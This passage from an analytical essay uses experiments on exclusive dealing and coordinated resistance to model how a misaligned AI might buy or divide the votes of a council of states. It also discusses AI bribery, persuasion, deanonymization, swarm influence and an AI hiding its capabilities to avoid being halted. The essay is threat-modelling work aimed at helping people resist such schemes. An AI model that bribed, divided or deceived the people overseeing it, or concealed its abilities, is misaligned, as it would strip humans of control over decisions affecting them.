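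In *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure* (Landeo and Spier, 2012), a fourth person played the rival, who made no decisions and earned money only if both customers refused. In some sessions, the rival could write freely to both customers after the seller had made its offers. These messages reduced exclusion and led sellers to offer more. Somebody who stands to lose from a deal but has no vote on it may therefore help the targets refuse.

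Targets can also benefit from talking openly with the buyer. Möllers, Normann and Snyder let a supplier and its two customer firms chat together. The three firms achieved a complete monopoly, and the two customer firms captured all the gains. Consumers bear the cost of a monopoly, so these firms were not resisting a scheme that hurt them. But the result suggests that open talk can greatly strengthen targets' bargaining position.

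The evidence on secret offers is mixed. Landeo and Spier found that secrecy weakened the seller. Boone and colleagues ran an extra treatment without communication in which neither customer saw the other's offer, and found about as much exclusion as with public offers. Exclusion cost sellers less in that treatment than when they had to make equal offers, though this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy. Landeo also describes an experiment by Martin, Normann and Snyder on what targets infer from private offers. Some firms behaved as if they held passive beliefs and others as if they held symmetric ones, so a theory that assumes either for everyone will be wrong about some targets.

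### Resisting a leader who shares the gains

In the exclusive-dealing experiments, sellers chose how much to offer, so it is hard to tell whether talk failed or the seller simply paid more. Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, studied a game in which the payment is fixed. A leader can take from one person, the victim, and give part of the proceeds to another, the beneficiary. The leader fails only if both resist. The payoffs are as follows:

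| | Leader | Victim | Beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader takes nothing | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Leader takes, nobody resists | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Only the victim resists | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Only the beneficiary resists | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Both resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |

The beneficiary earns more by giving in, whatever the victim does. A victim who expects this will give in too, so talk should make no difference. An enforceable pact would help, because together they get 14 if they both resist and only 11 if they don't. The victim could pay the beneficiary 3 for resisting, leaving the victim with 4 and the beneficiary with 10.

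Cason and Mui first tested the game with 144 students in Australia and the United States, who played 50 rounds and changed partners after each one. In half of the sessions, the victim and beneficiary could each send one private message after the leader's decision, saying whether they intended to resist. From round 21 on, both resisted 7.1% of the time without messages and 14.8% with them. Leaders took from somebody in 92.5% of rounds without messages and in 75.3% with them.

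The theory is therefore right that most beneficiaries give in, but wrong that resistance never happens and that talk is useless. Cason and Mui explain the difference by supposing that some people dislike a leader's unfair gain enough to give up money to prevent it. Such beneficiaries want to resist only if the victim will too, and messages help them find out. A selfish beneficiary profits when the leader succeeds and so has no reason to promise resistance, which means the victim can take such a promise as a sign that the beneficiary is not selfish.

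The messages fit this explanation. In the 890 cases in which a leader took from one person, victims said they would resist about three quarters of the time and beneficiaries about one third. Both resisted 1% of the time when only the victim had promised to, 12% when only the beneficiary had, and 48% when both had. Across all versions of the experiment, victims resisted about 30% to 60% of the time and beneficiaries about 10% to 30%, so a group's success depended mainly on the beneficiary, who had been paid.

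Leaders could also take from both people at once, which would raise the leader's payoff to 12 and leave each of the others with 2. Both victims do better by resisting together, just as two customers do with a low equal offer. Leaders made nearly half of these attempts in the first ten rounds, and the two victims jointly resisted 69% of those. After that, more than 95% of leaders who took anything took it from one person and shared the proceeds with the other. This shift fits the theory, because leaders moved from the scheme that coordinated targets can defeat to the one that is harder to resist.

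A leader who takes nothing earns 6, while one who takes from a single person earns 8 if the resistance fails and 0 if it succeeds. Taking therefore earns more on average as long as the chance of joint resistance is below 25%. At 14.8%, taking is still the better choice, which may be why leaders who faced people with simple messages kept taking in three quarters of the rounds.

Free conversation made a much larger difference. In *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015), joint resistance rose from 15% with restricted messages to 58% when people could write what they liked. At that rate, a leader who tried to take from one person would earn about 3.4 on average and would do better to take nothing. This is the strongest evidence against the prediction that talk cannot defeat divide and conquer. One likely reason free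 conversation helps more is that a victim can plead, explain why the leader's plan is unfair and ask for a promise, which they can't do with a single message about intentions.

The conversation also needs to be private. When leaders in an earlier version of the game could read the messages, people wrote different ones, and the leaders used them to choose their victims.

### Dealing with the same leader again

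The political scientist Barry Weingast argued that repeated dealings help people resist a leader, because a beneficiary who helps today can expect help tomorrow. Cason and Mui point out that the leader can use repetition too, by choosing anyone who resists as the next victim. They tested this with another 378 students. Some groups stayed together for 50 rounds, some for eight, and some for an uncertain number, with a one-in-eight chance of ending after each round.

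| How long groups stayed together | Joint resistance, no messages | Joint resistance, messages | Leader takes, no messages | Leader takes, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 7.1% | 14.8% | 92.5% | 75.3% |
| 50 rounds | 14.0% | 22.4% | 67.4% | 44.3% |
| Eight rounds | 8.4% | 16.0% | 79.8% | 60.1% |
| Uncertain, eight on average | 9.5% | 26.9% | 87.9% | 53.2% |

Without messages, repetition clearly restrained leaders only in the 50-round groups. Simple messages between people who would never knowingly meet again restrained leaders about as well. Leaders took the least when groups had both repetition and messages. Messages mattered most at the start. In the first round of the 50-round groups, joint resistance was 25% without messages and 81% with them.

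The resistance rates understate what the groups achieved, because a leader who meets determined resistance may stop taking, and a group with nothing left to resist drops out of the later figures. Joint resistance also varied widely around the averages, from 0% to 89% among the 50-round sessions with messages.

Leaders did punish beneficiaries who resisted. In the eight-round games that leaders went on to dominate, a beneficiary resisted alone in the first round nine times, and eight of those times the leader made that person the next victim. When the victim and beneficiary both resisted, the leader turned on the beneficiary in 10 of 13 cases.

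Cason and Mui then shuffled the labels of the two responders after every round, so that the leader could no longer tell who had resisted. In these groups, which had no messages, beneficiaries' resistance rose from 12.8% to 30.2% and joint resistance from 8.4% to 24.8%, almost enough to make taking unprofitable. A secret ballot could therefore help even when the buyer isn't using a pivotal bribe, because it would protect people against retaliation if they refuse. But the responders in this experiment still saw every choice in their group, which a secret ballot would not allow.

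### Larger groups, higher stakes and better buyers

The sums in these games were small. Students in the American sessions typically earned $25 to $40 over about 50 rounds, so a beneficiary who joined a successful act of resistance probably gave up about 20 cents. A Copenhagen customer who was excluded lost about 90 euro cents a round. People who give up 20 cents on principle may not give up a year's salary, although with larger sums victims would also lose more, which might make others more loyal to them.

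A buyer can also respond to resistance by paying more. In Cason and Mui's experiment, the leader could give the beneficiary only one extra point, however many beneficiaries resisted. The 58% resistance rate therefore shows that targets can defeat a small bribe by talking to each other, but not that they can defeat a buyer who is free to raise the offer.

Two-person groups also differ from a committee in how many targets must refuse. Both targets had to refuse, so either one could ruin the resistance by accepting. A committee of 101 that decides by simple majority can block a proposal with 51 refusals, even if the other 50 members accept. But 51 people may find it harder to trust one another than two do.

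Landeo describes an experiment by Smith that varied the number of customers and the share whose signatures the seller needed. Exclusion fell when the required share was higher and when customers could talk, while the number of customers had no significant effect. This is encouraging for larger groups, but because the seller had to make everyone the same offer, the experiment does not test whether they can resist divide and conquer.

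In another experiment, Cason and Mui replaced each individual in the repeated game with a group that made decisions together. Leaders took as often as before, and the others resisted just as often. Communication again helped to deter the leaders. The results may therefore apply when the targets are organisations, such as firms or unions, though the game still had three separate players.

The buyers were mostly learning as they went. In Copenhagen, sellers who could make two different offers at once earned 166 on average, but those who offered both customers between 36 and 236 earned 208, about a quarter more. A buyer who knew how people respond to each offer could have earned more than the typical student seller without any new scheme, so the observed prices may be higher than an expert buyer would need to pay.

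None of these experiments tested a pivotal bribe, which may be the scheme that matters most for a committee. In the Copenhagen game, the seller could promise each customer one point for signing, plus 335 if the other refused. Both should sign, for a total of two points. But if each customer had a one in four chance of refusing, as second customers did when a public offer covered their loss, the seller would keep the rival out 94% of the time and pay about 136 points on average when it succeeded. That is a little over half of what sellers actually paid. Customers who could talk freely might refuse more often, which would raise both the seller's bill and its risk of failure.

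## Applying the test to human groups facing an AI

The arithmetic doesn't require a human buyer, so an analyst can take the same steps when the buyer is a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with those of the people it deals with) and the targets are people, firms or states. But the models were designed with developers, lobbyists and monopolists in mind, and students played the buyers in most of the experiments, so any price for an AI's purchase is an inference.

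The models also cover only decisions that would leave every target worse off. Much of what an AI could offer, such as cheaper goods or better medicine, would benefit the people who accept it, so they would need no bribe. The models could apply to a vote among states on lifting a shared limit on what AI systems may control, if lifting it would harm every state.

### Would people divide or unite?

The view that people would split cheaply draws partly on history. Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) examines the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early sixteenth century. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers and fought far richer and more populous empires. Kokotajlo writes that Afonso, like Cortés and Pizarro, exploited local conflicts to gain crucial allies. These cases are good evidence that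 outsiders can use existing divisions, but weak evidence of how much they must offer, because many of the allies wanted help against an old enemy and epidemics also weakened the American empires. Kokotajlo warns that the cases don't prove anything about AI.

*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models a conflict between resisters, who want to stop AI from replacing human workers, and a movement that wants unrestricted deployment. The resisters' opponent is a group of people and companies rather than an AI. The sides fight a series of battles, and each side's strength in a battle depends on how many parts it has split into. Suppose the pro-AI side has four times the resisters' total strength but is divided into ten parts. By the paper's formula, the resisters win 60% of the time if they are united, 39% if they are split in two and 8% if they are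 split in three.

Each member must give something up at the start to unite, and any member can veto it. Going from two parts to one raises the chance of winning by 21 percentage points. For that increase, a member who values a benefit 5% less for each year of delay would sacrifice up to about four times the yearly benefit of victory. A member for whom each year's delay halves the value would sacrifice only up to a fifth of the yearly benefit. Members also hold back if they underestimate the harm or already feel certain that they will win or lose.

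The same model supports the more hopeful view, because it predicts that people will unite once they see a threat as serious, close and beatable. Park and Tegmark's evidence for their predictions consists of selected historical examples and public statements by AI leaders. They call this evidence preliminary, and it is too limited to settle which response is more likely.

### A council of 100

Suppose that 100 states will vote on a proposal that would cost each of them 1, and that it needs 60 votes to pass. The AI gains 80 if it passes, so the states lose more than the AI gains. If 41 of them refuse, the proposal fails. The AI's cheapest price depends on how the states can coordinate and how it makes its offers:

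| | Fixed payments, offered all at once | Fixed payments, offered in turn | Pivotal bribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | less than 1 | less than 1 | less than 1 |
| Non-binding talk | 60 | less than 1 | less than 1 |
| Enforceable pact with a fine of 1.5 for voting yes | 150 | at least 90 | about 92 |

If the states can't communicate, offering each one a penny is enough when every state expects the others to accept. In laboratory experiments, participants playing customers often refused very low offers even when they couldn't talk to each other, so the real price would probably be higher.

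Letting the targets talk to each other raises the AI's cost only if it offers fixed payments all at once. Even then, the AI can pay the required 60 and still make a profit of 20.

Under the pact, a court beyond the AI's influence fines every state that votes yes, and the states can cancel the pact only if they all agree. Each yes vote then costs the AI at least 1.5, so 60 votes cost at least 90. The AI gives up, so no state pays a fine.

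Voting rules could achieve the same result without a pact. If the states can talk, vote once in secret and make the AI offer everyone the same terms, the AI has to pay each of the 100 states at least 1, which is again more in total than the 80 it would gain. This defence works only if the council can detect side payments.

### Would the states believe the AI?

Pivotal bribes work only if the states believe that the AI could and would pay. If the AI offered these bribes to all 100 states and exactly 60 accepted, it would owe 60.60.

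Software could make a promise of money believable, as the programs for bribing Ethereum validators show. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) argues that AI agents with access to such programs could cause new kinds of harm, and believable bribes could be one of them. Requiring human approval before an AI agent can commit large sums would be a direct defence.

Promises about how the AI will behave later are much harder to believe. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies a theory in which two sides fight only if they disagree about who would win or can't trust each other to keep a deal. AI capabilities may grow quickly and in sudden jumps, so both sides can expect the terms of any bargain to change. Goldstein suggests limiting increases in capability and giving AI systems a place in democratic institutions.

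*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a two-period model. Humans can stop AI development after the first period, and they do so if they expect the second bargain to leave them worse off than the first, even when some later division would be better for both sides. A binding promise would solve the problem, but the AI may later be clever enough to get around it. Mohseni therefore recommends building such commitments while humans can still halt development.

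Goldstein and Mohseni treat this lack of trust as an obstacle to peaceful agreement, but it could protect the council. Suppose the states would permanently lose control over the AI, which could then take back whatever it had paid them. No payment would fully compensate them, so a state with the decisive vote would refuse any offer. The pivotal bribe would therefore fail, and so would offers made in turn, because early states accept only if they expect the AI to be able to buy the later ones. The AI would have to rely on miscoordination, which the states can prevent by talking to each other. The protection disappears if the states underestimate what they would lose, or if the loss is small enough for money to cover.

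An AI may also have to choose between hiding its strength and using it to bargain. Mohseni shows that if people would halt a highly capable AI, even an aligned one can gain by hiding its abilities, as long as tests are unlikely to catch it. But hiding its resources weakens the threat that keeps the price low when the AI makes offers one after another.

Today's AI agents give people other reasons for caution. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested them in a simulated workplace. Smaller models kept a promise even after the person they had made it to released them from it. Larger models, and models that reasoned before answering, dropped a promise when anybody told them to. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies a simpler failure, in which an agent promises a user something it can't deliver. These are faults in ordinary assistants, and a strategic AI might keep its word when that served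 its goals. But a state should ask who could cancel the AI's promise and whether the AI could carry it out.

### What the AI can see and whom it can reach

The pivotal bribe also requires the AI to see how each state votes. Treaties and commercial contracts are often public, but a secret ballot can hide individual votes. In the council, secrecy would raise the price to 60 even if the AI could make different offers to different states. Secrecy would also make it hard for a court to fine states that voted yes, so a pact that relies on such fines works better with open votes.

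Anonymity online is becoming less reliable. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents could use people's writing to link many pseudonymous accounts to their real owners, in minutes rather than hours. The test profiles were easier to identify than most. The result matters less for a paper ballot, which leaves no such text to analyse, than for people who discuss a joint refusal under false names and assume that nobody can trace them.

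An AI can hold many conversations at once, so it could easily approach the states separately. Recent experiments suggest it could also be very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems shifted people's views on policy by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did. In a separate test, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. Its advantage over coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to human writing speed and message length. A council could try limiting messages to its members in a similar way, though nobody knows whether this would work outside the experiment.

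AI can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports a second set of experiments, in which a short conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the effect on behaviour was mostly among people who already supported the cause, and signing a petition takes little effort. States that expect to lose from a proposal start out opposed to it and have far more at stake.

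People who haven't agreed to a conversation about a subject are also harder to persuade. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 people received a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, it argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation. Even after the researchers added features to encourage economic topics, 40% of the stealth group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

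This is good evidence against the idea that a chatbot could quietly change the minds of a whole population. It is less reassuring for a council of 100, whose members would probably read an offer addressed to them. The experiments also tested persuasion, not bribery. But if an AI could persuade each state that the others were about to accept, a bribe of a penny would be enough.

### Talking through channels the AI may influence

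If the states could talk only in separate groups of 40 or fewer, no group could block the penny offer, and the price could fall from 60 back to less than 1. Talking therefore helps the states only if enough of them can talk together and trust what they hear.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes how networks of AI-controlled accounts could undermine both conditions. The accounts would keep lasting identities, work towards a shared goal and adapt to people's reactions. They could make a view look more popular than it is, or tell different communities different stories to keep them apart. In the council, false signs of support would encourage each state to expect the others to accept, and separate stories would make it harder to gather 41 refusals. If people even suspected that such accounts were present, they might not trust a genuine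 promise to refuse.

Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as possibilities. They note that during Russia's 2016 influence campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. AI could remove some of the limits on campaigns run by hand. But according to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use.

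People may also move to places that are harder to infiltrate. Schroeder and colleagues expect some people to turn to smaller communities and verified news outlets, and suggest that platforms monitor accounts for unusual coordination and label suspicious posts. A council of 100 representatives can defend itself more easily than an electorate because its members can meet in person. Private conversation greatly strengthened resistance in Cason and Mui's experiments, though the groups were much smaller.

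AI tools might make these conversations easier. Schroeder and colleagues point out that disclosed AI assistance could help people take part despite language barriers or a lack of time. Translation and summaries could help 100 states compare their offers and agree on a response. The council would need to choose tools that the AI making the offers doesn't control, and have people check the important messages.

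### Can the targets bind one another?

In 2026, AI developers and their staff tried to coordinate to slow development. Their attempt is useful evidence of how hard it is for rivals to make a binding agreement, even when many of them say they want one. The comparison is imperfect because they were not responding to offers from an AI, and a developer that races ahead may gain from doing so.

Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported in July that employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed a joint statement. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement they signed, now has 1,171 signatories and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. According to the statement, competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and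 the technical and governance tools for slowing down together do not yet exist.

One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped the statement would help create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. It can prevent miscoordination, because people no longer have to guess whether others would join them. But a company could still gain by breaking an agreement, so the companies would also need a way to detect and punish violations.

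*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the co-founder of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots filed an antitrust suit alleging that the companies had made an illegal agreement that would make paid subscriptions less valuable.

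The suit has not established that the public statements amounted to an agreement, let alone an illegal one. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation. As in the dispute over Optimum's creditors, the legal risk comes from rivals restraining one another by private agreement.

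Huamani notes that Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least make them possible. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. A law could provide the enforcement the companies lack and would largely avoid the plaintiffs' objection. But it would not bind developers in other countries, which is why the staff asked for an international effort in their statement.

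These events partly support both views of coordination. Leaders of rival companies endorsed a common aim within a day, and more than a thousand employees signed on to a similar one. But this public support gave no company a way to hold the others to a slowdown. A group that expects to need an enforceable pact against an AI should therefore settle the legal questions before any offers arrive.

### Can the targets change their minds?

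Genicot and Ray's buyer saves money because its contracts are permanent. A firm that hands work to an AI could in principle take it back, but this becomes harder once the people who knew how to do the work have left. Keeping trained staff and working alternatives to the AI would preserve the firm's ability to refuse later.

An approval that expires after a year would also help the council, mainly because the states could see how the AI behaved before they voted again. That advantage disappears if the AI can use the first year to make itself impossible to remove. Expiry would not necessarily make the council's votes more expensive relative to the AI's gain, because a shorter approval is worth less to the AI but also harms the states less.

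People can also lose control without anyone setting out to buy it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary incentives could erode human influence over important parts of society, without a sudden advance in AI or an openly hostile system. A firm may replace workers with AI because its competitors do, although its own decision barely affects the overall result. The externality is the same as in the council vote, but there is no buyer whose offers the firms can refuse together. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call for regulation and international coordination. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress.

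Whether people can still bargain after an AI becomes powerful depends on what it needs from them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) gives an optimistic argument that doesn't rely on courts or on the AI caring about people. If there are several rival AIs, people can move away from one that takes too much, which reduces its future income. If they can't leave, they can threaten to produce only enough to survive, leaving little to take.

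Both threats work only if the AI still wants what people produce. Mohseni models what happens as that need declines. Suppose people need 30% of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. An AI that doesn't care about them might leave them that much if it would lose 40% of its output without their cooperation. If it would lose only 20%, it won't do so unless people can also threaten it with losses of more than another 10% of its output. Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that AI will become less dependent on people as it grows more capable.

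The AI's need for human help is not enough to give suppliers bargaining power if it can choose among them. When several identical groups can provide the same input, Mohseni finds that they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. A coalition that jointly controls the input can avoid this. Suppliers of chips or electricity might therefore have considerable bargaining power if they could make an enforceable pact, but that power would protect everyone else only if the suppliers used it on their behalf.
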